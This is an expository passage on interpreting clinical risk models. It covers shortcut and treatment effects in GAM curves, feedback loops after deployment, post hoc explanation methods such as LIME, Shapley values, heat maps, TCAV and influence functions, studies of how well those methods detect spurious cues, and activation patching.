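The test for steps goes through the points at which the fitted curve f changes value. At each one, it replaces the stretch between the two neighbouring points with a straight line, which gives a smoother curve f̃. It then compares how probable the patients' actual outcomes Y are under the two curves, given their features X:

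T = log P(Y | X, f) − log P(Y | X, f̃)

For example, if T is 3, the outcomes are about 20 times as probable with the step as with the slope. Repeating this on resampled data gives a confidence interval. The comparison is biased towards finding a step if it uses the training patients, because the program fitted f to their outcomes but did not refit the straight line.

The test for dips calculates the slope along the curve and finds the points where it changes sign. Lengerich and colleagues count only peaks, because a valley usually marks the healthy range. The pneumonia model's curve for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, has a valley at the healthy level of about 1 mg/dL and a peak at 3.5 mg/dL.

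#### Creatinine and sodium

APACHE II and SOFA, two scores that intensive care units use to grade severity, both have a cutoff at 3.5 mg/dL of creatinine. Under APACHE II, risk never falls as creatinine rises. In MIMIC-IV, however, after adjustment for the other recorded risk factors, risk is highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and then falls until patients with severely raised creatinine have a lower risk than patients with healthy levels. This drop is larger in MIMIC-IV than in the older MIMIC-III.

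Unlike the pneumonia data, MIMIC-IV has usable treatment records. They show that doctors' use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis, rises sharply when creatinine reaches 3 mg/dL and again at 6 mg/dL. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that this treatment protects the sickest patients and that patients with lower creatinine might benefit from it too.

The first half of that conclusion is plausible, but dialysis use only partly matches the changes in risk. The increase in dialysis at 6 mg/dL fits the fall in risk, but the increase at 3 mg/dL fits less well because risk peaks just above that point. The curve might instead reflect a difference between patients. People on long-term dialysis can live for years with very high creatinine, whereas a patient at 4 mg/dL may have kidneys that failed the day before because of a severe infection. Separately analyzing patients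 who were already on dialysis before admission would test this.

The second half needs a trial. In the invented table, treatment that works at level 8 does harm at level 2, and a doctor could not tell this from the observed risk at level 8. Lengerich and colleagues say that only prospective studies can establish a causal link between thresholds and outcomes.

The sodium curve has a similar dip in all three MIMIC collections. Risk rises above the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L, as expected, but begins to fall at 150, where doctors give more water and electrolytes. Patients above 155 have a lower risk than patients at 145. A model that ranked patients by this curve would direct fluids away from the people who most need them. Someone who used the model to choose a treatment target could be led to keep sodium or creatinine high.

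#### Effect sizes and changes over time

The pneumonia model has no curves to inspect for chronic conditions, but its terms for them are sizeable. A history of chest pain lowers the predicted odds of death by more than 30%, asthma by 20% and chronic lung disease by 18%. For a patient at the average risk of 10.9%, a 20% reduction in the odds lowers the risk to 8.9%. Lengerich and colleagues found that these effects hardly depend on the kind of model or training algorithm, as one would expect if they reflect a pattern in the data.

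Some signs of treatment are weaker in later data. In MIMIC-II, risk climbs steeply as blood urea nitrogen, another measure of kidney function, rises from 20 to 35 mg/dL, then stays flat up to 100. The climb is much smaller in the later datasets. Lengerich and colleagues attribute this to better treatment and the use of scores that combine several measurements. This is a reasonable guess, but intensive care and its patients changed in many other ways over the same years.

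#### What a step can measure

A sharp step in risk is better evidence about the effect of treatment than a dip. Patients just below a strict threshold are nearly the same as patients just above it, except that only those above it are treated, so the height of the step estimates the effect of treatment at the threshold. At the strict hospital, risk approaches 24% just below level 6 and is 12% at level 6, so treatment saves about 12 in 100 patients at that level.

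Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design. In *From cutoff to causality*, Schaffer and Tomlinson (2026) discuss using it to evaluate electronic alerts for acute kidney injury. Hospitals across Wales introduced these alerts in 2014, and a set rise in creatinine triggers them. Schaffer and Tomlinson write that such a threshold mimics randomisation if all the assumptions hold. One assumption is that nothing else relevant changes at the threshold. The estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, so doctors at the strict hospital could not use it to decide whether to start treating at level 4.

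Dips allow no such comparison, since patients at levels 4 and 8 may differ in many ways besides treatment.

### The age curve in the pneumonia model

The 2015 pneumonia model also has steps in its curve for age. The curve is flat at about −0.27 from 18 to 50, rises slowly until 66, and then climbs quickly, passing zero at around 70 and reaching +0.20 at 82. It has small jumps at 67 and 86. The doctors who prepared the same data for logistic regression in the 1990s divided age into bands. Two of those bands, 64 to 68 and 84 to 88, would have hidden the jumps.

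Caruana and colleagues think the jump at 67 may be real, because the error bars there are fairly narrow. They suggest that recent retirees may be less active, have different health insurance, or be slower to seek care. They suggest that the jump at 86 may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, perhaps without realising it, or that it may be an artefact, since the error bars there are wider. They also mention overlap or interaction with other variables, whether or not the database recorded them.

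These explanations lead to different expectations about further data.

| Explanation of a jump | In a second dataset | In treatment records | If practice or policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | It disappears | No change at that age | Nothing to observe |
| Doctors treat older patients differently | It appears where doctors have the same habit | Treatment changes at that age | It shrinks or moves |
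| Retirement or insurance | It appears where people retire at the same age | Patients arrive later or sicker, but get the same care | It moves with the retirement age |
| Ageing itself | It appears everywhere | No change at that age | It stays |

The first test is to look for the jump in a second dataset, because the other tests are wasted effort if the jump is due to chance. This test can only rule out chance, since a jump caused by a habit that doctors share across the country will appear in every American dataset. Treatment records can then separate what doctors do from what patients do. A change in guidelines is the most convincing test if some hospitals adopt it earlier than others, because a jump caused by treatment should move at those hospitals first.

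Insurance does not easily explain the jump in the death rate, because Americans become eligible for Medicare, the public insurance programme, at 65, two years before the jump, and better access to care ought to lower the risk of death. Better access could still raise the death rate among inpatients if it changed who came to hospital. Ageing is also unlikely to cause a jump within a single year.

The MIMIC collections are a partial second dataset. Lengerich and colleagues report jumps at ages 50, 55 and 60 that have smoothed out over the years, and one at 80 that persists in all three collections. They don't report jumps at 67 or 86. Because MIMIC covers intensive care patients with all kinds of illness, this doesn't refute the pneumonia jumps, but it doesn't support them either. Jumps at round ages suggest human decisions, since the body doesn't change abruptly on a particular birthday. But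 Lengerich and colleagues compare only the sodium and creatinine curves with treatment records, so the cause of the jump at 80 is also unresolved.

### When the model changes the care

So far, doctors alone have chosen the treatments in the records. Once a hospital follows a model's predictions, the model also influences treatment, and this affects the next set of records. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of feedback. In a model feedback loop, decisions based on earlier predictions affect which data are available for later training or testing. In an outcome feedback loop, those decisions change patients' outcomes, which are then used in later training.

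In the invented triage hospital, an outcome loop reverses the model's risk ranking with each retraining. When the hospital sends patients with asthma home and gives the others intensive care, mortality is 20% with asthma and 4% without. A model retrained on these records ranks patients with asthma as higher risk, so the hospital gives them intensive care and sends the others home. Mortality is then 6% with asthma and 12% without, so after the next retraining the hospital sends patients with asthma home again. Each model fits the records it was trained on but is wrong about the patients it is used for. Retraining on fresh data is the usual remedy for a model that has become inaccurate, but here it continues the cycle.

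#### Harmful predictions that come true

At the hypothetical cancer centre that withdraws radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, the feedback loop stabilises, which is worse because the model can harm patients without its AUC falling. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be both self-fulfilling, meaning its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful, meaning some group of patients does worse than before.

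Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the first group, but only 20 of the second group would survive without it.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the AUC of a model that sorts patients into two groups is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity here is the share of survivors whom the model placed in the group with the better prognosis, and specificity is the share of patients who died whom it placed in the other group. Before deployment, both are 60/100, so the AUC is 0.60. After deployment, sensitivity is 60/80 and specificity is 80/120, so the AUC rises to 0.71 even though 20 more patients have died.

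The pattern does not require extreme assumptions. In simulations with treatments that help on average, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. The policy is also realistic, since doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

A model's measured accuracy can also fall because doctors used it well. Suppose that, without treatment, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 20 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack, and that doctors use a model to give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. Both groups then have 20 heart attacks. The AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.50 because the drug prevented 20 heart attacks, and a hospital that judged the model by its AUC would withdraw it.

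Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates, gives a better warning of harm. The cancer centre's model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20% did. However, calibration can also fail when a model helps patients, as with the heart attacks. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, its use either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. A model that improves care must therefore lose calibration. If the cancer centre retrained its model to correct the miscalibration, the new model would predict 20% survival, match the records, and recommend the same harmful policy.

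These proofs assume that the model uses one yes-or-no feature and that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Under those assumptions, anyone can tell whether the model did harm from the old policy, the direction of the change in AUC, and whether the predicted outcome is desirable (such as survival) or undesirable (such as a heart attack). Real hospitals treat some patients and not others, so they need to track treatments and outcomes in each group.

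Comparing outcomes before and after deployment gives weak evidence, because other things at the hospital change in the meantime. van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which some doctors, chosen at random, have access to the model and others do not. If patients whose doctors have access do worse on average, the model is doing harm, even if its AUC is high.

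## Explain a black-box model's predictions, and check the explanation

The researchers could see the steps and dips in the pneumonia and creatinine curves because they could plot the model's terms. A neural network that reads X-rays has no such terms to plot. To learn what it relies on, developers usually turn to post hoc explanations, in which a separate method explains a trained model's predictions. Many of these are attributions, which score each part of an input by how much it contributed to one prediction.

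These explanations can be wrong about the model. A few striking successes made the methods popular, but in later tests they were much less reliable when nobody knew which cue to look for.

### Scores for the parts of one input

#### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case. LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a picture. It makes many altered copies with some parts missing (a missing patch turns grey) and runs the black-box model f on each copy z. It then fits a linear model g to the outputs by minimising

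Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. The coefficients of g are the scores, and LIME keeps only a handful so that the explanation is short.

Suppose a pneumonia detector outputs 90% for an X-ray that shows a shadow on the lung and a hospital's metal token. The output is 40% with the token greyed out, 30% with the shadow greyed out and 10% with both greyed out. If all four versions have equal weight, the linear fit gives the token 35 percentage points and the shadow 45. If the version with both greyed out has almost no weight, because it is furthest from the original, the scores approach 50 and 60. Both sets of scores reasonably summarize the same model, so anyone comparing LIME scores needs to know how the weights were set.

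LIME can score only the parts of an input that it is given. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". A list of image patches can't explain that label because no patch is responsible for it.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a text classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. It classified 94% of held-out messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. That word was in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. Training it without many of these words lowered its accuracy on the newsgroup messages to 88.6% but raised it on the web pages to 69.0%. Most people without machine learning experience could pick the better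 classifier after seeing explanations for six messages.

The best-known example is a classifier that used snow to distinguish wolves from huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately made it a bad classifier by training it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Two of the predictions were wrong. The classifier had labeled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky.

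| | Before seeing LIME's explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped, although some of the change may have come from looking at the same ten pictures twice. It was also an easy case, because snow is plain to see and nearly half the students had thought of it before seeing the explanations.

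#### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its players. When we apply them to a model, the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. We add the features one at a time, record how much each one changes the output, and average each feature's changes over all possible orders.

The token and the shadow can be added in only two orders. If the token comes first, it raises the output by 20 points, from 10% to 30%. If it comes second, it raises the output by 50 points, from 40% to 90%. Its Shapley value is the average, 35 points. The shadow adds 30 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its value is 45. The two values add up to 80 points, the difference between 10% and 90%. With 20 features there are about a million combinations to evaluate, so programs usually estimate the average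 from a sample.

A risk model needs a value for every feature, so someone has to decide what a "missing" one means. The usual solution is to average the model's output over values from other patients, but there are two ways to choose those patients, and they can lead to different conclusions about which features the model uses.

Suppose a model outputs 90% for patients from hospital A and 10% for everyone else, ignoring all other features. Half the patients come from hospital A. All of them had a portable scan, and nobody else did. To explain the output for a patient from hospital A, one method fills in missing features with values from randomly chosen patients. When only the scan type is known, the average output stays at 50%, so the hospital gets 40 percentage points and the scan gets none. Another method fills in missing features using only patients who match on the known ones. Everyone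 with a portable scan is from hospital A, so knowing the scan type raises the average output to 90%. The hospital and the scan then get 20 points each, even though the model ignores the scan type.

The first method is therefore the right way to find out what a model depends on, but it runs the model on impossible patients, such as one from hospital A without a portable scan.

If this method is applied in log-odds to a GAM without pair terms, it returns the centred terms that Caruana and colleagues plotted. A Shapley value for asthma then equals the centred asthma term, so it needs the same investigation.

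#### Heat maps

For images, the most common attribution is a heat map that colours each pixel by its score. The simplest kind scores each pixel by the gradient, the rate at which the model's output for a class changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. The gradient can miss an important cue. If a detector's output for pneumonia is already so high that it has levelled off, dimming the token slightly won't change the output, although removing the token might reverse the prediction.

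Several methods are meant to improve on the plain gradient. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image, usually black, to the real one, and multiplies each pixel's total by the difference between the two images at that pixel. If the blank image is black, any pixel that is black in the real image scores zero, even if the model relies on its being black. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it works backwards through the network.

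Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead divides the network's score for a class among the input pixels. It passes the score back layer by layer, giving each neuron a share, called its relevance, in proportion to its contribution. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The relevances of the pixels add up to the original score.

People often misread heat maps. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. They tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. They then showed heat maps to 50 people and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the network. People correctly identified the more important one 52% of the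 time, when guessing would give 50%. Those who were wrong were about as likely to be very confident as those who were right.

### Test a concept or trace the training data

A heat map shows which parts of an image have high scores, but not what the network responded to there. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a classifier that recognises doctors. Pixel scores do not show whether the person being a woman affects the prediction, so a tester needs a score for that concept.

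Kim and colleagues' method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), provides such a score. To test whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" class, the tester collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, and records the activity that each produces in one layer of the network. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets. The direction at right angles to its boundary is the concept activation vector v, which represents "more striped". For each zebra picture x, the method then calculates

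S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the activity in that layer and h is the rest of the network, which turns this activity into a score for "zebra". S(x) is positive if a small step towards "more striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. If S(x) is positive for 80 of 100 pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8. The TCAV score doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a concept that matters very little could still have a TCAV score of 1.

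Even a random set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In the caption experiment, the TCAV scores closely matched what the networks used.

They also tried the method on a network that grades eye damage from diabetes. For mild cases, the score was high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up. This fitted the network's known tendency to grade mild cases as moderate.

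Another approach traces a prediction back to the training data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how the model's error on a test case would change if a certain training example had been absent. Retraining without each example in turn would take far too long, so they estimate the answer with

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The two gradients show how the losses on the test case and the training example change with the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which accounts for how strongly the other examples constrain the parameters. Removing z from n examples changes the test loss by about −I/n. For a logistic regression on handwritten digits, these estimates closely matched the results of retraining.

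To look for a shortcut, a developer can take an X-ray with a hospital tag and rank the training images by their influence on the model's prediction for that X-ray. If nearly all the most influential images also have the tag, the model probably relies on it. The meaning of the score's sign varies between papers. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies the method to text, reverses Koh and Liang's sign, so a positive score means that removing the example would make the model less confident.

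### The horse classifier and SpRAy

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports a shortcut that nobody had planted. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

They compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. A Fisher vector classifier is an older type of image classifier that summarises small regions of the image statistically and feeds the result to a linear model. The neural network was much better overall, but on horses the two were almost equal, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%.

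LRP heat maps showed that the neural network relied on the horse and rider, whereas the older classifier often relied on the lower left corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag near the bottom that researchers had overlooked for almost a decade. When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognised a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the same classifier labelled the car a horse. These edits are stronger evidence than the heat maps because they show directly that the tag changes the output.

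Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to sort heat maps when there are thousands, too many to examine by eye. SpRAy computes a heat map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to a common size and groups similar ones by spectral clustering, which compares each pair of maps. The clustering also produces a series of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large gap between two successive ones suggests that the groups are distinct. A person then only needs to look at a few maps from each group.

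SpRAy found four groups among the older classifier's horse pictures. In one, the classifier used the horse and rider, and in another, it used hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it used the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. SpRAy separated these two groups because it compares where the scores are high, and the tag's position depends on the picture's shape.

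SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network that manual inspection of the heat maps had missed. The network needed square inputs, so the developers had padded each picture by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced a strip of plain blue, which the network used to recognise them. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

In a clear example of the method, Delzer and Bender coloured half of the zeros red in a set of handwritten digits. SpRAy then separated the heat maps into two groups, one where the model used colour and one where it used the digit's shape. For larger datasets, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) plots an intermediate result of the clustering as a two-dimensional map, so that a person can look for unusual groups without deciding in advance how many there are.

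### When nobody knows the cue

The horse tag suggests that explanations can reveal unexpected shortcuts, but one success does not show how often they fail. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues measured this using models in which they had deliberately introduced faults (*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022).

They used three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising dog breeds. In each, they added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class as a cue. For example, they put the tag on hand X-rays of children before puberty.

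To check whether a model had learned the cue, they added the cue to other images and measured how often the model's prediction flipped. They called a model spurious if this rate was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. They therefore knew what a good explanation of each of these models should show.

They then compared heat maps using a measure of visual similarity called SSIM. They describe scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. There were three main comparisons:

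- The known-cue measure compares a spurious model's heat map, for an image with the cue, to an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high score is good.
- The unknown-cue measure compares the maps of a spurious and a normal model for images without the cue. A high score is bad, because someone looking at such images could not tell the models apart.
- The false-alarm measure compares the maps of a normal and a spurious model for images with the cue. A high score is again bad, because the normal model seems to use the cue too.

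The results for hand X-rays were as follows. The row marked "normal model against ideal map" is a second check for false alarms.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known cue, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Unknown cue, tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
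| Normal model against ideal map, tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods marked the tag when the image contained it and the model relied on it, but none marked the blur properly. The last row is the most worrying. A normal model does not use the tag, yet its heat maps were moderately similar to a map that marks only the tag. A developer who saw a bright tag on one of these maps could easily reject a sound model. Guided backpropagation was the best at marking the tag when the model relied on it, but it was also the most likely to mark the tag when the model ignored it.

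Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the unknown-cue scores that heat maps do not reveal a shortcut in images without the cue. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because three of the methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on their scale, so the maps of spurious and normal models did look different. But a developer normally has only one model and would not know which differences were a sign of trouble, since two normal models trained from different starting points may also have different maps.

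TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur, and it raised no false alarms. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the scores for spurious and normal models were too similar to reveal a problem.

Influence ranking worked for all three cues if the test image contained the cue and the researchers knew to look for it among the top training images. Otherwise it could be falsely reassuring. A common check on such rankings is the share of top images that belong to the same class as the test image, and this share was higher for models that relied on spurious cues.

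#### The study of 200 users

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge the dog breed models. About half had trained a machine learning model. The researchers told one group, chosen at random, about possible spurious cues, but not the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, as a control, only the predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

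| Explanation | Untold, normal model | Untold, spurious model | Told, normal model | Told, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No explanation led untold users to reject a spurious model. Among told users, only those with TCAV did so, and only for visible cues.

The explanations were still of some use to the untold group. All three lowered the rating of spurious models from 4 to 3, a statistically significant change. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, untold users also rated spurious models one point below normal ones, the same gap as for told users with TCAV. The told TCAV users differed in rating spurious models below the middle of the scale. The study measured willingness to recommend a model, not whether users identified the cue. A user might notice the stripes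 and still think the model good enough, or reject it for some other reason.

### Do the explanations contain the information?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the explanations often do contain evidence of a shortcut, but in a form people cannot see.

They first criticised the similarity measures. In a toy test, heat maps made of random noise scored above 0.96 on all three, so a useless method got a nearly perfect score on the known-cue measure. Adebayo and colleagues had found that pairs of random images have an SSIM below 0.1, so SSIM seems to depend heavily on the kind of image and how the maps are prepared. The measures also use different units for heat maps, concepts and training images, so scores can't be compared across these types of explanation.

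Cardozo and colleagues therefore replaced the human viewer with a classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to predict which kind of network an explanation came from. Its accuracy on explanations from the other 60 networks is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than guessing.

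| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (integrated gradients) | 0.72 to 0.83 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80 to 0.89 | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71 to 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.72 |

The ranges cover three cues: a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image. With the three-dimensional shapes, spurious networks could be identified from their heat maps at least 98% of the time, even when the images did not contain the cue and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that would alert a person to the problem.

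This is good evidence that learning a shortcut changes a network's explanations in ways that extend well beyond the cue. But a developer can't yet use this method to find an unknown cue. The researchers trained the second classifier on 140 networks whose status they knew, and tested it on new networks with the same cue. A developer who could build such a training set would already know the cue. The approach would be more useful if a classifier trained on many different cues could recognise a network that relied on a new one.

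### Put the cue into words

A tester without a list of cues can also have a program describe the parts of the input that matter. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) does this for sound.

Their method divides a recording into 0.1-second segments, silences different combinations and records how the classifier's output changes. As in LIME, a simpler model, here a random forest, learns from these results which segments matter. The method keeps the most important 10% of the recording and silences the rest. Six audio-language models, which can describe sounds in words, then caption what remains. Once they have captioned 30 recordings of a class, a language model picks out up to five recurring concepts from each captioner's descriptions. A concept counts only if it appears for at least three of the six captioners.

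To test the method, the researchers trained classifiers on recordings in which one type of sound always occurred with another. They concluded that a classifier had learned a shortcut if its recall, averaged over the target class and all the others, was significantly lower on recordings without the accompanying sound.

| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with it | Recall without it | What the method reported |
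|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | Laughter, applause |
| Bird and wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car and male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Dog and clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | Barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

The method identified three of the four learned shortcuts. For the fourth it reported only "continuous sound", though someone listening to the recordings could probably tell it was wind. It did not report a clock for the dog classifier, which had not learned that shortcut. It also did not report any of the accompanying sounds for five classifiers trained on recordings without them.

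The method raised no false alarms about the planted sounds, but for the applause classifier trained without laughter, it also reported a beep, crowd noise and an explosion. Crowd noise was common in the applause recordings. The captioners apparently mislabeled clapping as an explosion, and the beep may have been a fragment of music. A developer would have to investigate all three. Four learned shortcuts are also too few to estimate reliably how often the method succeeds.

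Even so, it removes the main difficulty in Adebayo and colleagues' study, because users don't have to specify what to look for. UNMASK does something similar for text and also confirms each pattern with edits.

### A procedure for checking an explanation

The first step is to choose inputs that contain the suspected cue and explain the output for the class associated with it. If a hospital's token is more common in pneumonia cases, this means explaining the pneumonia score for X-rays with the token. A heat map for an X-ray without the token can look sound even if the model relies on the token. TCAV also requires choosing that class, and influence ranking requires a test image with the cue.

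An investigator with no suspected cue can start by computing explanations for the whole class and clustering or captioning them, before looking at individual cases. A few random examples can easily miss a cue. If it appears in 20% of a class's images, as the copyright tag did, there is an 11% chance that none of ten random images contains it. If it appears in 2%, the chance is 82%.

The next check compares the model with two others on the same inputs. The first is a normal model trained on data in which the cue and the label are unrelated, with a flip rate that confirms it ignores the cue. If its heat maps also highlight the token, a bright token on the original model's map is not evidence of a shortcut. The second is a model trained to rely on the cue. If the explanation method does not reveal the cue even in this model, as with the background blur, then failing to find the cue in the original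 model is not evidence that the original ignores it. Training two extra models may take a lot of compute, but a small network is often enough to show that a method cannot detect a certain kind of cue.

What the explanation suggests is a hypothesis to test with an edit and a control edit. If these show that the model depends on the cue, a heat map that doesn't highlight the cue is no reason to doubt that finding.

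A heat map that reveals no spurious cue is weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on one. The images may not have contained the cue, or the cue may be spread over the whole image, like contrast or blur. It may also be in the same place as the thing the model is supposed to detect, like the chest tube in X-rays of a collapsed lung.

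## Intervene inside a neural network

Anyone with a network's files can record its internal activity as well as its outputs. A common way to study this activity is to train a probe, a small classifier that uses it to predict some property of the input. Suppose a probe can tell from a pneumonia detector's activity whether an X-ray came from a portable scanner. The detector then encodes the scanner type, but its predictions may not depend on it.

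They may not. The probe has found a correlation between the activity and the scanner type, but the detector's later layers may ignore the part of the activity that the probe uses. The probe may also have found something else. If patients scanned at the bedside are sicker, a probe trained to recognise portable scans could be responding to signs of severe illness. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON Decomposition*, criticise methods that ask of one concept at a time whether it is decodable from a layer, because they flag concepts that merely correlate with the outcome or with each other. (Concept activation vectors avoid part of this problem, since TCAV also checks how the output responds to a change in the concept's direction.)

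To learn whether the output depends on some activity, the tester has to change that activity and see what happens.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes a component of the network, usually by setting its activity to zero or to its average. Activation patching replaces a component's activity with the value it had when the network processed a different input.

Take a toy detector with three internal neurons. The first is 1 if the lung has a shadow, the second is 1 if the hospital's metal token is in the picture, and the third is 1 if the picture came from a portable scanner. Otherwise they are 0. The log-odds of pneumonia are

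−3 + 2 × shadow + 3 × token + 0 × scanner

X-ray A has a token and came from a portable scanner. X-ray B has no token and came from a fixed scanner. Neither shows a shadow. Patching takes three runs:

1. Run the detector on A, which gives log-odds of 0 (a probability of 50%), and save the activity of each neuron.
2. Run it on B, which gives log-odds of −3 (5%).
3. Run it on B again, but set the token neuron to 1, the value saved from A, and let the detector finish its calculation. The output rises to 50%.

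Repeating the third run with the scanner neuron instead leaves the output at 5%. The output doesn't depend on this neuron, even though a probe could read the scanner type from it perfectly. Ablation leads to the same conclusion. Setting the token neuron to zero in A lowers the output from 50% to 5%, while setting the scanner neuron to zero changes nothing.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the effect of a patch in Pearl's notation:

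m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x)

Here x is the input, a is the component's activity, a′ is its value on the other input, and m is the output the tester cares about. In the paper's example, a language model must continue "The teacher" with "is" or "are", and m is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". If setting one neuron to its value for "The teachers" raises m sharply, the model uses that neuron to choose the verb. As with an edited input, this measures only the effect on the model's output.

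Each patch needs its own run, which is too slow for a network with millions of components. Marks and colleagues therefore estimate the effects from gradients. The simplest estimate multiplies the gradient of m with respect to each component by the change in that component's activity. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass give estimates for every component. These estimates are usually close to the true effects but are too low in some early layers, so Marks and colleagues average the gradient over ten points between the two activities.

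### Which neurons respond to the cue

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, score individual neurons by how far they focus on a known cue. The score of neuron i is

s_i = (1/N) Σ_j ( Σ b_ij · m_j / Σ b_ij )

For each of N images, b_ij is a heat map, reduced to ones and zeros, of the pixels that matter most to the neuron. The mask m_j is 1 wherever the cue is. The inner sums run over pixels. If the heat map marks 100 pixels and 80 of them lie on the cue, that image contributes 0.8 to the average.

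In one of their datasets, made up of skin lesion photographs, a coloured calibration patch appears in nearly half of the benign training images and none of the malignant ones. For testing, the researchers pasted patches onto malignant images too. ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, recognised 57% of malignant lesions without a patch and 37% of those with one.

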